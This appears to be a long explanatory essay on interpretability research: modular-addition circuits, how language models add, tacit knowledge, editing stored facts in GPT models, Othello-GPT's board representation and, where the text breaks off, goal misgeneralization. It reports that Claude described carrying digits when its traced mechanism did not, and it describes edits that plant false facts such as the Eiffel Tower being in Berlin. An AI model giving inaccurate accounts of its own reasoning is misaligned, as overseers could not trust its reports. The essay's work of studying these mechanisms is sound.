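McCracken and colleagues accepted that clock and pizza circuits might compute the waves very differently. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same group, rejects this. They examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons by frequency, and looked at the shape formed by each group's activity over all inputs. Both networks produced the disc of midpoints that was supposed to distinguish pizza circuits.

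They then trained 703 networks of each kind and compared which inputs activated each neuron most. Networks with constant and ordinary attention gave very similar results. A network without attention that received its two inputs side by side was clearly different, because its neurons formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, on which each point records the positions of a and b separately. Since the disc is a flattened version of the torus, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that all these networks use the same family of shapes. They also conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

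Their evidence supports a shared mechanism in most neurons better than it supports the complete absence of a clock. The proof that a clock cannot arise assumes that every first-layer neuron is a wave in a plus a wave in b, but they found that in ordinary transformers a few neurons also contain a wave in the sum a + b, which is what a clock would compute. When they repeated Zhong and colleagues' symmetry test on every combination of inputs and outputs, the results for the two kinds of transformer overlapped, so the test could not classify every network, but the two groups still differed strongly.

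### What each description predicts

Most of this dispute disappears once we specify the level of description. Zhong and colleagues' two networks can have different algorithms at the level where multiplying coordinates and averaging them count as different steps, but the same algorithm at the level where the steps are to represent the inputs as waves and add up the support for each answer. Causal abstraction allows this because a detailed algorithm and a simplified version of it can both match the same network.

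Researchers can choose the level of description that best predicts what they want to know. The detailed descriptions are better at predicting errors. For example, the pizza algorithm implies that nearly opposite pairs will fail first, and they did when Zhong and colleagues removed circles.

A recent study shows how detailed predictions can be. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analysed networks without attention for p = 23. For mathematical convenience, they assumed that each neuron squares its input, which gives the pizza's weak factor in squared form. On one circle, the useful part of the score is then

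cos²(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b−c)) = ½cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼cos(w(2b−c)).

The first term is largest when c is the right answer. The others are largest when c is 2a or 2b, so two wrong answers should each get about half the right answer's support. For 20 + 45 modulo 59, those wrong answers are 40 and 31. If the phases are suitably spread, the rest of the noise cancels across neurons. He and colleagues show these extra peaks in the scores of a network with squared responses.

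The detailed description also helps explain the effect of an intervention. The networks were trained with ReLU, which He and colleagues then replaced with other functions. With the absolute value or x², accuracy stayed at 100 percent. With x or x³, it fell to about 4 percent, which is chance for 23 possible answers. They found this result surprising and explained it afterwards. ReLU is half of x plus half of its absolute value, and if the neurons' phases are evenly spread, the halves of x cancel and only the absolute values remain. Like the absolute value, x² gives the same result for x and −x, but x and x³ do not. An explanation that follows the result is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, but McCracken and colleagues' general algorithm offers no explanation, because it doesn't specify how neurons produce their waves.

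The abstract description is more useful for networks nobody has examined yet. It can be used to predict how many frequencies a network will need for a larger p without knowing whether the network will average or multiply. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) provides some evidence from a very different architecture, an image generator that learned modular addition with pictures in place of numbers. The generator also encoded its inputs as periodic waves and combined them using trigonometric identities. A description that mentioned attention weights would not have applied to it as easily.

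Separating the levels does not settle every disagreement. Zhong and colleagues report that ordinary transformers implement the clock, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues deny that it occurs naturally. Both claims are about the same step at the same level, so they cannot both be right about the same network. Researchers could test them by removing all but one circle from each of several hundred ordinary transformers. If accuracy regularly fell for pairs of inputs nearly opposite each other on the circle, the clock would be a poor description of those networks. If accuracy did not depend on the distance between the inputs, as in the transformer that Zhong and colleagues examined, the disc of midpoints would not be the whole mechanism.

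## Does a language model follow the rule of addition or many heuristics?

A language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text, and researchers disagree about whether it learns a general method or many narrow tricks. Cognitive scientists had a similar dispute in the 1980s. David Rumelhart and James McClelland (1986) trained a network to turn English verbs into their past tenses. It gave the regular ending to many verbs it had never seen, and for a while it added "-ed" to irregular verbs, as children do. They concluded that behaviour can fit a rule even if the mechanism doesn't contain it. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince (1988) replied that the network only associated sounds with sounds, whereas the English rule applies to a verb whatever it sounds like. They cited its mistakes on unfamiliar verbs, such as "membled" for the past tense of "mail".

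### Many narrow heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B on all four arithmetic operations, with numbers up to 300. The researchers swapped activity between problems to find the circuit, the parts of the model that do the arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, a few components carry the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the text, where neurons in the middle and late layers produce the answer. This circuit accounted for 96 percent of the model's score for the correct answer, which the researchers used as a stand-in for accuracy.

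About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough, and most of them responded to a simple pattern. One was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Another responded to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The researchers listed such patterns, and 91 percent of the neurons matched at least one. The standard for a match was fairly loose, since a neuron could qualify even if up to 40 percent of the problems that activated it most didn't fit the pattern.

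Interventions supported the account. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy fell an average of 29 points from 95 percent on problems with that pattern, and less on other problems. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums.

The account explains errors less well. Llama3-8B got 97 percent of the additions right. More heuristics applied, on average, to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, although the researchers had suspected that it failed when too few applied. The heuristics gave slightly less total support to the correct answer on the problems it got wrong. That is a reason for the errors, but it doesn't let anyone predict from the numbers alone which sums will go wrong.

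### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and the models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent right. They found that the activity for a number a is close to a weighted combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

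The first term places the numbers along a line. Each pair of waves places them on a circle, with one full turn every T numbers. Together, the line and circles make a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating these circles, as in the clock algorithm. The table shows how this would work for 36 + 59, with positions in fractions of a turn.

| Circle repeats every | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | Answers at that position |
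|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 95 and 195 |

The line separates 95 from 195, so the model can find the answer without carrying a 1. It could in principle add using the line alone, but small inaccuracies would make the answer wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line almost perfectly to GPT-J's representations of numbers, yet for sums below 100, adding along it gave the right answer less than 20 percent of the time, while GPT-J itself was right over 80 percent of the time.

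To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers replaced the activity for a number with the fitted version. In GPT-J, this raised the correct answer's score by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activity. Layers 14 to 18 mostly build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. When the researchers also replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with values from a helix formula, the model kept about 75 percent of its performance with the real values. But they could not isolate the step that would make this the clock algorithm, in which two helices are combined into one. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama3.1-8B, and they think that model probably uses a modified method.

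The helix explains GPT-J's errors better than the school method does. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 74 percent were off by exactly ten. Someone using the school method gets an answer ten too small by forgetting a carry, which can happen only when the last digits add up to 10 or more. But such sums were not significantly more common among the answers that were ten too small than among the other errors. If the right answer is 95, then 85 and 105 are in exactly the same place as 95 on the helix's three smaller circles, and only the largest circle and the line distinguish them from it.

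### Rough size and last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and traced how these features influenced one another on a single prompt. They then tested the resulting hypotheses by changing features in the original model.

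For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. On one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for an answer that ends in 5. Together these give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5. The estimate supplies the tens digit, so this method doesn't need a separate carry either.

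This case study traces one correct answer, so it can't show what share of Claude's sums the two paths explain or where the method fails. Lindsey and colleagues say their tools gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, across all kinds of tasks, and that even the successes captured only a small part of the mechanism.

### Do the three accounts conflict?

The choice of models does not fully explain why the accounts differ, since GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B appear in both of the first two. The choice of problems explains a little more. Nikankin and colleagues included all four arithmetic operations, and roughly 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so addition could have its own method.

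Most of the apparent conflict comes from describing the model at different levels. A neuron that favours odd answers and a neuron that favours multiples of 5 look like unrelated heuristics, but together they serve the same function as the first two rows of the table. Claude's two paths divide the work similarly. The small circles give the last digit, and the largest circle and the line give the rough size. In 2024, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* had already reported that models use slow waves for the size of an answer and fast ones for properties such as whether it is even. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found the same types of feature in individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as in Claude, and noted that Nikankin and colleagues had already found them.

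The remaining disagreement is whether the model has to work out the sum before it chooses what to write. On the helix account it does, but if the heuristics are an unordered bag, each can support the answer directly. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, using questions such as which month is six months after August. August is the eighth month, so a model that adds first would get 14 and then convert it to February.

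The researchers copied part of the model's activity from the month question into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60 percent of trials, the model answered with the predicted sum, here 14, or that sum plus 100. It also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. Copying activity from 6 + 8 into a month question tended to produce February. The model therefore computes a sum that it can use in different ways, which is hard to explain if each heuristic only raises the scores of particular answers.

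Feucht and colleagues traced much of this step to 28 neurons in one layer, which fall into groups whose responses repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. Each neuron shifts the activity in some direction, and the shifts within a group add up to the right position on its circle. In the smallest group, one neuron responds to sums of an even and an odd number and the other to sums of two even numbers. Switching off both made the model more likely to choose a neighbouring number. Each of these two neurons alone is a narrow heuristic, but the groups together carry out an addition step that works for many pairs of numbers.

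When the researchers switched off all 28 neurons, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95 to 24 percent. When they kept these and switched off every other neuron in the layer, it fell only to 86 percent, mostly because of sums with two large numbers. Both tests left the rest of the network intact, so the 28 neurons explain most of what one layer does, not the whole calculation.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls this a truly general and reliable algorithm with many interacting parts, and argues that it supports trusting the model on unseen examples as long as the circuit still determines the answer. That claim may be too strong, because researchers have tested the mechanism in only one model, on numbers up to 100. Within that range, though, the evidence favours a shared method of addition over a set of unrelated heuristics.

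### The method Claude described

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, with one path estimating the sum and the other computing the last digit.

There are then three answers to the question of which rule Claude follows:

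- Its explanation describes the school method.
- Its output fits addition, but any correct method would produce the same output.
- The traced mechanism combines an estimate with a memorised table of last digits.

"It adds" and "it combines an estimate with a last digit" can both be true, because they describe different levels. Claude's own explanation, "it carries the 1", is a claim about the steps, as is the description of the mechanism, and the tracing doesn't support it. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to Claude having learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while acquiring the circuits that add through a separate process. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it adds, though it is good evidence of how people describe addition.

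The evidence that the two paths exist is stronger than the evidence that no part of the model carries digits. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) points out that carrying is essential to the standard algorithm, and asks whether the addition circuits found so far are unique and faithful or merely incidental. It cites a study that used probes to detect carries in a model's activity but did not show that the model used them.

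A model may add differently when it writes out its working before it answers, because later steps can then use a carry that is already in the text. Changing a written carry would test this. If the next digit changes accordingly, the written step is part of the mechanism. The written step may not be part of the mechanism, since in the tests by Barman and colleagues a model often reached the right sum after writing a wrong step.

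### What would count as evidence for a rule

A model that has learned a general rule should succeed about equally often on all the inputs the rule covers, but GPT-J does not. Its accuracy was 80.5 percent on sums of numbers below 100 when the prompt included an instruction, but 23 percent in tests by Nikankin and colleagues, who used larger numbers and no instruction. Llama3.1-8B does much better, but it represents each number up to 999 as a single token and would need further steps to combine the several tokens that make up a longer number. Uniform success would make a collection of narrow heuristics less likely, though it could never rule out every function like quus.

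Different tasks that need the same rule should also share internal steps. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) copied the weights of a small adder into a larger network, then trained the larger network mostly on subtraction. It used the addition circuits for both addition and subtraction. In Claude, the feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems, for example in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. There it helps the model predict the year 1995, because the year before the first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

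Narrow heuristics can also be reused, so reuse alone does not show that a model follows the rule of addition. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that neurons in three Llama 3 models mostly kept the same heuristic whether a problem was in symbols, words or code. Claude's feature for 6 and 9 covers only one of the 55 pairs of last digits in a complete addition table. But people who use the school method have memorised that table too, so a memorised entry can be part of a general method. Researchers therefore have to find out whether the entries together cover every case and whether the model combines them in the same way each time.

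Errors are often the most useful evidence, because methods that give the same right answers tend to make different errors. GPT-J's errors count against the school method, but they don't distinguish the helix from a bag of heuristics, since a bag with precise heuristics for the last digit and vague ones for size would also produce answers off by ten.

### Can a model learn a rule and still break it?

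Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, used invented languages to study imperfect rule-following. They described each language in a prompt without examples. The languages combined features that are rare or absent in real text, so relying on familiar word patterns would often produce the wrong output. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a version of Llama without instruction training, and Qwen with and without step-by-step reasoning, and collected 50 outputs from each for every rule.

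The models often made mistakes, and some did much better than others. But for every rule, at least one model's outputs clearly shifted in the predicted direction, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that surface patterns in text cannot fully explain this behaviour, and that the models must represent some of what the instructions mean.

The exact matches are stronger evidence than the shifts, because a model is unlikely to produce a complicated translation by accident when familiar patterns favour something else. A shift shows that the instruction influenced the output, but a few heuristics triggered by words in the prompt might have a similar effect. Even so, these models received their rules in the prompt rather than learning them from examples, and the experiment measured only outputs. The experiment shows that a model can represent a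 rule and apply it unreliably, but not that any particular arithmetic mistake is a slip of this kind.

To establish that, researchers have to look inside the model, as they did with the month questions. Llama-3.1-8B got 82 percent of them right when the interval was a year or less, and most of its errors came when the answer fell in the following year. It also failed on longer intervals, such as twenty months after October. But when Feucht and colleagues copied the model's activity from questions it had answered wrongly into addition problems, the correct sum (30 for twenty months after October) appeared in 63 percent of trials. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

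## What must be true for a model to know something?

Someone who judges Llama-3.1-8B by its answers will conclude that it did not know which month comes twenty months after October, but someone who looks at its internal activity might reply that it at least knew the sum. Both accept the same experimental results, so they disagree about what knowing requires.

The philosopher Martin Davies proposed an answer in 1990 for the neural networks of that time. Budding (2025) applies it to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*

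### Three grades of knowing a rule

At the lowest of Davies's grades, a system merely conforms to a rule, meaning its outputs match those the rule gives. At the highest, it represents the rule explicitly. A program that answers "Paris" by retrieving the stored sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has explicit knowledge, and a programmer with access to its database can read that sentence. Tacit knowledge falls in between. A causal structure inside the system matches the rule and guides the system's behaviour, but the rule isn't written anywhere in the system.

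A network can easily conform to a rule, as Budding shows with the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. If all the cats in the pictures have pointy ears and slitted pupils, and all the dogs have floppy ears and round pupils, the network conforms equally to the rule that pointy ears mean cat and the rule that slitted pupils mean cat. The two rules give different answers for a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils, so researchers could use one to test which rule fits better. But Budding points out that the result would still only describe behaviour. If the network answered "dog", the rule about ears would fit better, but the network might be responding to snouts. To credit it with tacit knowledge of the rule about ears, researchers have to find something inside it that responds to ears and affects the answer.

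This requirement is also a reply to an objection that the philosopher W. V. Quine raised against Noam Chomsky in 1970. Chomsky had explained people's speech by rules of grammar that they know but cannot state. Many sets of rules fit what a speaker says, so Quine asked what makes one of them the set that guides her. On Davies's account, the internal causes of her speech determine which set it is, and experiments can investigate those causes.

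### Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge

Budding explains the conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

Semantic description requires that the network's inputs and outputs stand for something. Language models meet this condition easily because words refer to things. Describing the inputs by their meaning also groups them. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" belong together because the same fact determines how to complete both.

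Causal systematicity requires the network's internal processes to follow these groups. One mechanism, which Davies calls a causal common factor, must take part whenever a sentence about the Eiffel Tower leads to "Paris", and another must do the same for the Brandenburg Gate and "Berlin". A network that had memorised every sentence separately would give the same answers without any common factor. Researchers can tell the two kinds of network apart by intervening on them, because changing a common factor changes every answer about the tower, while changing one memorised entry changes only one.

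The condition of syntactic structure requires all the inputs in a group to share a property that triggers the common mechanism. Davies means a physical property, such as a pattern of activity, not a grammatical one.

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail this last condition. They represent a word as a pattern across many units, and the pattern varies with context, so the pattern for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns have nothing in common, nothing can trigger the same mechanism each time, and the network can't be causally systematic either. This verdict groups such networks with lookup tables, which seems harsh if they can handle sentences they have never seen.

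Budding replies that it is enough for the network to give similar patterns to inputs with similar meanings, even if those patterns have no identical part. She thinks this similarity lets the network recognise the inputs and process them in the same way. Language models do this with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words.

This concession may be unnecessary for transformers in simple cases. Their first layer gives a token the same embedding in every sentence, apart from any signal for its position, and the patterns for "coffee" diverge only in later layers. All prompts containing "Eiffel Tower" therefore share a property at the input, as Davies required. Budding's weaker condition matters more for prompts that refer to the tower in other words, such as "the iron tower on the Champ de Mars". But similarity does not guarantee a shared mechanism. "Paris" and "Berlin" probably have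 similar embeddings because both are capitals, yet the network must treat them differently. The case for tacit knowledge therefore depends mainly on interventions.

Budding also accepts that the observer's concepts partly determine which semantic description fits a structure. Suppose researchers find a unit in the cat-and-dog network that raises the score for "cat", and they describe it as responding to pointy ears. Someone else might describe it as responding to triangles near the top of a head. The two descriptions agree on ordinary photographs but differ on a dog in a party hat. Another unit might respond to a mixture of edges and textures that everyday language has no word for, although specialists might invent one. Observers can describe a unit only with the concepts they have, but switching it off has the same effect whichever concepts they use.

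### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Budding's main evidence comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They studied how GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They first looked for the activity that matters most, using a method called causal tracing:

1. Run the model normally and record all its internal activity.
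2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that it usually fails to answer "Seattle".
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the recorded activity at one layer and one word, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activity at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward modules, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately.

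Meng and colleagues then treated a matrix of weights in one of these modules, W, as a memory. It receives a key k, which is the activity that identifies a subject, and returns a value Wk, which carries facts about that subject. To make the memory return a new value v* for the key k*, they replaced W with

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records how keys usually vary together. Multiplying W′ by k* turns the second term into v* − Wk*, so the result is exactly v*. The values for other keys also shift, but only to the extent that those keys resemble k*. In the simplest case, C has no effect and k* is (1, 0). The key (0, 1) then returns the same value as before, while the value for (0.6, 0.8) moves by 60 percent of the difference between v* and Wk*.

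Budding describes an edit, made with this method, that caused a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then wrote that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Meng and colleagues edited a model to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model then credited him with inventing the first vaccine, but it described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer both before and after the edit.

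They also tested 7,500 such edits on GPT-2 XL. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one for 96.4 percent of paraphrases, up from 24.7 percent before editing. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, such as other places in the same city, the model preferred the true answer 75.4 percent of the time, down from 78.1 percent. Budding sees this as roughly what changing a common factor would do, since the edits affected other wordings of the same fact and had little effect on other facts.

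The edits did not carry over to reversed sentences. Meng and colleagues report that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin might therefore still answer "the Eiffel Tower" when asked for a famous tower in Paris.

Davies defined causal systematicity relative to a pattern in the inputs and outputs, so whether the model counts as systematic depends on which pattern we choose. It is largely systematic for sentences that name a landmark and ask for its city, but not for the wider set of sentences that connect the landmark and the city in either direction. "It knows where the Eiffel Tower is" could refer to either pattern, and when people say this about each other, they usually expect both.

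### Does a successful edit show where a fact is stored?

Meng and colleagues took the success of their edits as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. On average, edits worked best in the middle layers and at the last token of the subject's name, as causal tracing had suggested. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether causal tracing also showed where edits would work best for individual facts.

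*Does Localization Inform Editing?* used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, completed correctly. It traced each fact and then tried to overwrite it at different layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, and editing works by changing the stored fact, edits should work best at the layers where tracing found that fact. But edits achieved an average of 99 percent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and over 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent.

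Hase and colleagues then tried erasing and strengthening facts, since knowing where a fact is might help more with those tasks, but it didn't. Tracing was most useful when they edited the model to give the right answer to the noisy prompts used in tracing, and even then it explained only about 3 percent more of the variation.

On one interpretation, information builds up over many layers, and an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. An edit could therefore change the answer even if the fact is not stored in the edited layer. Tracing would show where activity carries a fact, while editing would show where a change can affect the answer.

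Budding discusses this result and accepts that tracing may not reliably locate common factors, which might be spread over several layers. Inferring a common factor from the paraphrases is also a problem, because the editing method builds its key from the model's activity at the subject after many random openings and chooses a value that gives the new answer after such openings. The new fact may therefore generalise partly because the researchers designed it to, whether or not the old one did. A better test would damage the supposed common factor without writing in anything new, then check whether the model loses the old fact in every wording at once.

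Hase and colleagues tested two fairly small models on short English prompts, and larger models may behave differently. Their results don't settle whether GPT-J has tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, but they show that a researcher can change what a model outputs without first finding where it stored the original fact.

### Does Othello-GPT know the board?

Facts like the tower's location stay the same throughout a text. In a board game, the facts change with every move, so researchers can test whether a network keeps track of them.

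In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds a square.

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) emphasises, the network never saw a board or the rules and only learned to predict the next move. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), up to 99.99 percent of the moves it chose were legal. When Li and colleagues removed a quarter of the possible games from the training data and tested the network on the full range, 99.98 percent of its moves were still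 legal. This is strong evidence that the network doesn't rely on a lookup table of whole games, but it could still be using a large collection of small rules about neighbouring squares, which would also work in new games.

Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activity. Probes that could learn curved boundaries did well, but linear ones did badly, so the network seemed to represent the board in a complicated way. These probes were trained to distinguish black discs from white ones. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and two colleagues found that the network instead represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). With these labels, linear probes recovered the board almost perfectly.

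The labels matter because a black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "theirs" on White's. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine "this disc is mine" and "it is Black's turn" with an XNOR, which no single weighted sum can compute. The simpler labels, "mine" and "theirs", are also useful to the network because they make the rules for a legal move the same for both players.

The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* distinguishes a representation's content, which is what it is about, from its vehicle, which is the pattern of activity that carries the content. Researchers had concluded that Othello-GPT's vehicle was complicated when they had been looking for slightly the wrong content.

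A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the board to choose moves, so both teams also intervened. Li and colleagues changed the network's activity until the probe reported a different disc on one square, then let the network continue. Its predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when that board could never occur in a real game. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by pushing the activity along the direction for "mine" or "theirs". There would be no reason to expect these results if the network used a collection of rules that went straight from past moves to the next one, without representing the board.

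Later studies found representations of the board in other networks too. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes research that found linear representations of it even in transformers with one layer and one attention head. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99 percent accuracy, without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned similar features. They consider this much stronger evidence than earlier studies provided. The similarity across models makes it less likely that the result is a coincidence in one network, but a match between features and the board doesn't show how the models use those features.

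### How the network works out the board

A network that represents the board accurately might still calculate it by an untidy method. The 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argued that many of OthelloGPT's neurons apply narrow rules. For example, a neuron might mark a disc as flipped if someone has just played a certain square and the squares between it and the disc are occupied. Such a rule is often right, but it can fail if the line doesn't end in a disc of the right colour. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* searched for such neurons systematically and found that short rules about the board described roughly half the neurons in one layer well.

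As with the arithmetic heuristics, this evidence is compatible with a more general description. The network may use the narrow rules to update its record of the board, then use that record to work out the legal moves. But the narrow rules make it less likely that the network applies one general procedure for flipping discs to every line on the board. So the network may know the board but know the rule for flipping discs only in the weak sense of conformity, or only for the positions that its narrow rules cover.

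### Testing a whole world model

If a network works out the board from many narrow rules, its record might be accurate in most positions but inconsistent across whole games. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) develops tests for such inconsistencies. The tests apply to any world with definite states and definite rules for moving between them, such as a board game or a street map.

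A high rate of legal moves can be misleading evidence that a model keeps track of a game. In a version of Connect Four where each column holds a very large number of discs, players can choose any column that isn't full, and no column fills up for a long time. A model that picks columns at random will therefore make legal moves almost every time while keeping no record of the board.

Their tests compare longer sequences. If two lists of moves lead to the same board with the same player to move, the same continuations are legal after both, and the model should accept the same ones. If the lists lead to different states, some continuation is usually legal after only one of them, and the model should accept it only there. This difference may not appear until several moves later, so a test of only the next move could miss it.

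Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi routes in New York. The models nearly always proposed legal turns, and some were good at finding routes. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the models' outputs, it contained streets that do not exist. Forced detours also made the models much less reliable. For Othello, the results depended on the training games. A network trained on random legal games passed almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games did badly, although most of its moves were legal. Random games probably help because they include many positions that good players avoid.

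In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues asked what models trained on sequences learn most readily when given a new task. They fine-tuned Othello models to output the board. When a model's board was wrong, it often still allowed the same next moves as the correct one. This suggests that the models had learned to distinguish positions mainly by which moves were legal, and less by where every disc was. This is consistent with the probe results, because a network can contain information about every square and still rely more on some of it.

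These tests measure something different from what Davies's condition requires. A lookup table of every possible game would pass the consistency tests, even though it has a separate entry for each game and no causal common factor. Conversely, a network could use one mechanism for all the positions it handles and still fail in some positions because the mechanism is faulty.

### Four standards for "knows"

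The table compares the evidence for the tower's location and for the Othello board under four standards.

| Standard | What it requires | The tower's location | The Othello board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Right outputs | Met for ordinary prompts | Met, if legal moves are enough |
| Decodable information | A probe can recover the fact | Not tested by tracing or editing | Met, with "mine" and "theirs" |
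| Causal use | Changing the information changes the output to match | Met for edited facts, though not necessarily where the model stored them | Met |
| Systematic use | All cases that depend on the fact change together | Largely met for paraphrases, not for reversed sentences | Depends on the training games |

A system can meet one of these standards without meeting the next. For example, Hu and colleagues note that researchers can use activity in many parts of the visual system to decode what kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. They also warn that showing a part is causally used does not establish what it does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region stops the bird's song, but after permanent damage to the region the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits, so its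 effect did not reveal what the region itself does.

Some disagreements about these systems are about the model, and the people who disagree expect different experimental results. Experiments can answer whether an edit carries over to reversed sentences, whether Othello-GPT uses its record of the board, and whether it treats two move sequences that lead to the same position alike.

Other disagreements are about the meaning of the word "know". Many philosophers define knowledge as justified true belief, so a model can't know that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, because that is false. But the edited model may recall "Berlin" by the same kind of mechanism it used to recall "Paris". Someone who requires truth will count only the original fact as knowledge, while someone who uses Davies's account may treat both alike. They would still expect the same result from any intervention. As in Kripke's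 argument, "Berlin" is a mistake because of facts outside the network.

Budding sets this dispute aside and uses "tacit knowledge" because Davies and AI researchers already do. She also mentions the objection that tacit states are not beliefs, since a person can use a belief in many contexts but uses tacit knowledge of grammar mostly to form and understand sentences. That objection is partly about the word, but it also suggests testing whether a model uses the tower's location only to complete sentences about the tower, or also to plan a trip and estimate the distance from Rome.

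The term "world model" causes similar confusion. One researcher may use it to mean that a probe can recover the board, while another means that the network's predictions are consistent over whole games. They can reach opposite conclusions about the championship network while agreeing on every result. Someone who only needs legal moves in ordinary games can rely on that network's behaviour, but someone who wants it to analyse unusual positions should first check that its predictions stay consistent in those positions.

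## How general is the goal or trait that training produced?

People usually describe what a model pursues or knows in order to predict what it will do in new situations. But several goals can fit everything the model did in training and still lead to different actions later.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an assistant that learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. The assistant scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. It looks for weights that give the flights Alice chose the highest scores. Alice's own weights are −1 per unit of cost, −5 per stop and −3 for a night flight. The assistant learns 1, −5 and 2, so it treats high prices and night flights as advantages. The table shows one of Alice's past choices and a new choice.

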